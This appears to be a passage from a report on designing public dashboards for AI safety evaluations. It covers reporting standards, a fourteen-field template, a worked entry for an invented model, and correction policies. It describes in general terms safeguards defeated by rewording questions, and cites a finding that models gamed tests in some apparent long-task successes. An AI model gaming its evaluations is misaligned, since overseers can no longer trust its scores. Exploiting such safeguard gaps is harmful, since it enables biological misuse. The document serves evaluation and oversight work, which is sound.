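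A STREAM score should not appear on a public dashboard as a measure of safety. It rates how well a developer reports its tests, so a dangerous model with an excellent report would get a high score. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe, but many lay readers would probably take "STREAM: 90%" to mean that the model is safe.

Audit cards cover the people doing the testing in more detail. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The researchers gave 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 a score of 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only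 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of auditors. Readers could usually learn what the evaluator did, but not whether the evaluator had a reason to favor the developer.

The third source is the guide ISED published for an international network of government AI institutes. It asks every evaluator to report at least five things: the purpose of the test and the situations it applies to, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. This is a good minimum for a small team that can't complete all of STREAM. The guide also warns that templates need to stay flexible, because rigid ones can encourage gaming.

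None of these standards has a main heading for what the developer did about the results, so a dashboard meant to get weaknesses fixed needs to add one.

### Fourteen fields

The table applies the six tests to a dashboard of biology evaluations. "Institute" means a government AI institute that has agreed to store hazardous material securely.

| Field | Audience | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
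| Model and exact version | Public | Until release | A result may not apply to the version a buyer gets |
| Threat and threshold | Public | None; publish before testing | Nobody can move the threshold after seeing the result |
| Who tested and who paid | Public | None | Readers can look for conflicts of interest |
| Access and time | Public | None | A clean result after four days means less than one after a month |
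| Method | Public in summary; institute in full | None | Readers need to know what the score measures |
| Elicitation | Public: hours, tools and budget; developer and institute: everything | Review of the full details after 12 months | Shows effort without giving attackers a set-up to copy |
| Score with uncertainty | Public | Until release | Stops readers from treating small differences as real |
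| Human baseline | Public | Same as the score | Shows whether a score is high |
| Results without and with safeguards | Public | Until release | Either result can mislead on its own |
| Harmless requests refused | Public | Until release | Exposes a model that looks safe because it refuses everything |
| Weaknesses by count and status | Public: number, severity and dates; developer: everything | Count at release; method after a successful retest and time for others to check | Puts pressure on the developer without explaining the attack |
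| Developer's response | Public | 30 days after the private report, or at release if sooner | Separates fixed problems from ignored ones |
| Redactions | Public | None | Shows how much readers have to take on trust |
| Condition of the test | Public | At least once a year | Shows whether the public questions still give useful scores |

Waiting until a model's release to publish its score makes rivals less likely to learn from it how close the competition is. Models that a developer uses internally for a long time should be an exception, since employees could misuse them or they could cause harm on their own. For these models, the evaluator could publish an overall judgment of risk and keep the score private.

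The developer's response field needs a deadline because a blank field doesn't show whether a company received the report yesterday or has ignored it for six months. If the developer hasn't replied within 30 days, the dashboard should show "no response" and the date the evaluator sent the report.

Most readers won't want all 14 fields at once. Evaluation Cards offers separate research and policy views of the same data. A biology dashboard could show buyers a two-sentence summary, the safeguard results, the unfixed weaknesses and the developer's response, with the rest one click away. The summary should not contradict the full entry.

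### The fields people will argue about

**Rankings by weakness of safeguards.** A ranking could shame the worst developer into improving and help buyers avoid its model, but attackers can also use it to choose which model to misuse. Suppose 100 people each try to misuse one of five models, with 20 people using each model. Each person has a 1% chance of success with four of the models and a 10% chance with the fifth, so the expected number of successes is 2.8. If a ranking leads half of the people using the safer models to switch to the weakest one, the expected number rises to 6.4.

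If the ranking also leads the developer to fix its model before anyone exploits it, the number falls to 1. In this example, the ranking would need about a two-in-three chance of prompting a fix that fast to break even. The evaluator should instead show each developer its own rank privately and list models alphabetically in public. Buyers could still filter for models that pass a fixed standard. Attackers could look for the models missing from that list, so the evaluator should give developers time to fix serious weaknesses before publishing it.

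**Full transcripts** let readers catch successes that shouldn't count. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR finding that in at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the model had gamed the test. At a 16% rate, a single randomly chosen transcript of a success would probably not show the problem, but 20 would have a 97% chance of including at least one that does, although a reader would still have to notice it.

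The evaluator should publish only a random sample of transcripts from the harmless questions and give the whole set to the institute, because successful biology transcripts can stay dangerous after a fix. It should also say how it chose the sample and whether the sample is representative, since the harmless questions may be easier. A single hand-picked example, which meets STREAM's minimum, helps readers picture the test but doesn't let them check the grading.

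**Elicitation details.** STREAM calls for prompts, tools, time limits and other details, while the Frontier Model Forum would share most of them only with trusted experts. Evaluators can partly meet both aims by publishing scores at more than one level of effort. In STREAM's sample report for an invented model, the average score is 47.3% with the standard set-up and 63.7% with better tools, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. These scores show readers that the first figure understates what the model can do, without showing them how to build the better set-up.

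**Single safety grades.** Busy readers like a single grade, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives one to each company. A grade can be useful for judging a company's general practices, where strength in one area may partly make up for weakness in another, but it works badly for separate dangers. Suppose one model's safeguards score 95 for hacking, 95 for fraud and 40 for biology, while another's score 75 for all three. The first model has the higher average, 77 against 75, but is much easier to misuse for biology. If the dashboard has to show one grade, it should be based on the lowest score. Even then, adding a new category can lower a model's grade when the model itself hasn't changed.

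### A completed entry

This entry is for Larch 2, an invented model, and uses the biology test from earlier sections. The evaluator publishes the entry on 15 May, the day the developer releases the model.

*Summary: Larch 2 knows more than the average biologist about fixing the laboratory procedures in this test. Its safeguards block most direct questions, but the developer has not fixed a known way past them.*

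| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Larch 2, build of 20 March; identical to the released version |
| Threat and threshold | A novice using the model to produce a dangerous virus. Set on 1 March: a score above the biologists' average means the model needs strong safeguards, and the safeguards fail if the model refuses fewer than 180 of 200 reworded questions |
| Who tested and who paid | A nonprofit, with money from a charitable foundation. The developer gave free access to the model but no money |
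| Access and time | Four weeks; prompts and replies only, with safeguards off and on. The developer refused an interview with the team that chose the safeguard filter |
| Method | 200 written questions about faulty laboratory procedures. A second model graded the answers; people checked 20 and agreed with 19 of the grades |
| Elicitation | 80 hours of work and a set of search tools raised the score from 48% to 62%. Full details: withheld because of misuse; an institute has them; review in 12 months |
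| Score with uncertainty | 62% (95% confidence interval 55–69%) |
| Human baseline | 30 biologists averaged 45% (39–51%). In the laboratory, 20 of 50 students succeeded with the model and 15 of 50 without it, a difference of 10 percentage points (−9 to +29) |
| Results without and with safeguards | Off: 62% correct. On: refused 190 of 200 direct questions, but fewer than 180 after one style of rewording. **Fails the threshold** |
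| Harmless requests refused | 30 of 1,000 |
| Weaknesses by count and status | Three found. One of high severity, reported 1 April, not fixed. Two of low severity, fixed and retested on 1 May |
| Developer's response | Confirmed receipt on 4 April and accepted the finding. Promised a fix by 1 May and missed the date. No new date |
| Redactions | One by the evaluator (misuse) and one by the developer (trade secrets). The evaluator is 90% confident that the safeguards are inadequate; the public evidence alone supports about 60% |
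| Condition of the test | New this year. 20 harmless questions published today, 180 kept private. Next review of this entry: 14 June |

The laboratory result shows why every comparison needs a margin of error. The groups differed by ten points, but with only 50 students in each, the true effect could be anywhere from a small drawback to a large benefit. It would be wrong to announce either that the model helps novices or that it doesn't.

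The evaluator gives the rewording result as "fewer than 180" instead of the exact number, 60. A buyer only needs to know that the model failed, and attackers could learn from the exact number how well the rewording works. The sixth test still applies, so the full entry should mention that an institute has the exact figure.

A hospital purchasing manager could use this entry to demand a date for the fix before signing a contract. The developer's head of safeguards already knew about the weakness, but now has to explain the missed date to customers. Another evaluator can see that the developer declined an interview and ask for one next time.

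A bad entry for the same model might read:

*Larch 2. Biosafety grade: A (95%). Ranked 2nd of 12. Boosts novices' laboratory success by 33%. Independently verified. Download the complete logs.*

Almost every number here comes from a real result in the test, yet the entry is misleading and dangerous. The 95% is the share of direct questions that the model refused, and the entry leaves out the rewording that defeats the safeguards. A rival that refused 188 questions would rank lower, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 33% is the increase from 15 students to 20, and the entry omits that the real effect could be zero. Readers can't tell from "independently verified" who checked what, and without a version or date they can't know whether the grade still applies.

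The link to the logs is worse, because the download would probably include the hazardous questions, successful transcripts and the exact rewording. Attackers could then learn the details of a weakness that the entry hides from buyers.

### When to publish, correct and remove an entry

The evaluator should update the dashboard when a new model version is released, an evaluation ends, a deadline passes or a retest is completed. Before each update, the evaluator should give the developer a short time, perhaps five working days, to point out factual errors. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies before finalizing them. The developer can add its disagreement to the entry but shouldn't be able to delay the update.

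An entry also needs to say what would make its result obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new use for the model, as Staufer and colleagues suggest for audit cards. When the developer replaces Larch 2's safeguards, for instance, the refusal results should turn gray and carry the label "earlier version" until someone repeats the test. Evaluation Cards has an optional field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained.

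Tests become outdated too. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how this made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In such cases a dashboard should replace the single figure with "more than 5 hours", or stop using the test.

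When METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, it re-estimated scores for 14 of the 33 models it had measured. METR (2026) explained that some of the others were no longer available, needed major changes to the software around them, or had never been near the frontier. METR kept the old scores on its page, labeled separately, which lets readers check earlier claims without mixing results from two different tests.

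Corrections should be just as visible. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Metavert reports that the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0. METR recorded the correction in a dated log. A good log also includes the old and new values and whether the change affects any conclusion. If a correction moves a model across a threshold, the evaluator should write directly to known users, because a manager who has already made a decision has no reason to reread the page.

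If the evaluator discovers that a supposedly harmless transcript contains a dangerous step, or that a published detail identifies an unfixed weakness, it should take the file down immediately and tell the developer and the institute. It should leave a short notice with the date and a general reason, such as "one file removed for safety review", because a more specific notice could point people toward copies of the file.

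Removing a published item rarely makes it private again, because the evaluator can't control the copies. Other dashboards republish results, people save screenshots, and developers may already have collected the page as training data. Metavert was still explaining the difference between METR's two figures in October, seven months after the correction. An evaluator should treat a removed item as public when estimating risk, and ask the developer to fix the underlying weakness as if attackers had read about it. Removing the item is still worthwhile if most of its likely readers haven't found it yet.

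### How to tell after a year that the dashboard has failed

The builder should choose the signs of failure before launch, for the same reason evaluators set thresholds before a test. The numbers below are examples for a dashboard with a few dozen entries.

| What to measure | Sign of failure after a year |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Of 20 intended users, fewer than four can name a decision that the dashboard changed |
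| Fixes | Developers fix published weaknesses no more often, and no faster, than similar ones reported only in private |
| Understanding | More than one reader in five misinterprets the summary |
| Freshness | More than a quarter of entries cover versions that developers have replaced |
| Gaming | Scores rise on this test but not on a different test of the same ability |
| Misuse | A developer finds attackers using material that only the dashboard had published |

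Comparing public and private reports is the best way to find out whether publication had an effect. If developers fix 60% of published weaknesses, publication may not be the reason, since they may fix 60% of privately reported ones too. The evaluator should keep the two groups as similar as possible, because developers will respond faster to severe weaknesses whether or not they are published.

A small dashboard will struggle to show whether its findings lead to fixes. If it reports 12 significant weaknesses in a year and the true response rate is the 14% in the Belfer Center's study, there is about a 16% chance that no developer will publicly respond to any of them (0.86¹²). With 20 findings, the chance falls to 5%. Builders could combine their results with other evaluators' or wait another year before drawing a conclusion. They can act on misuse sooner, because one confirmed case is enough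 to justify withholding that kind of material.

If readers misunderstand the summary, the builder can rewrite it. If they understand it but never use it, the builder would probably do more good by spending the money on private tests and retests that developers have agreed to act on. A builder who closes the dashboard should remove anything hazardous and leave the other old entries online with a prominent closing date, so that nobody mistakes them for current results.
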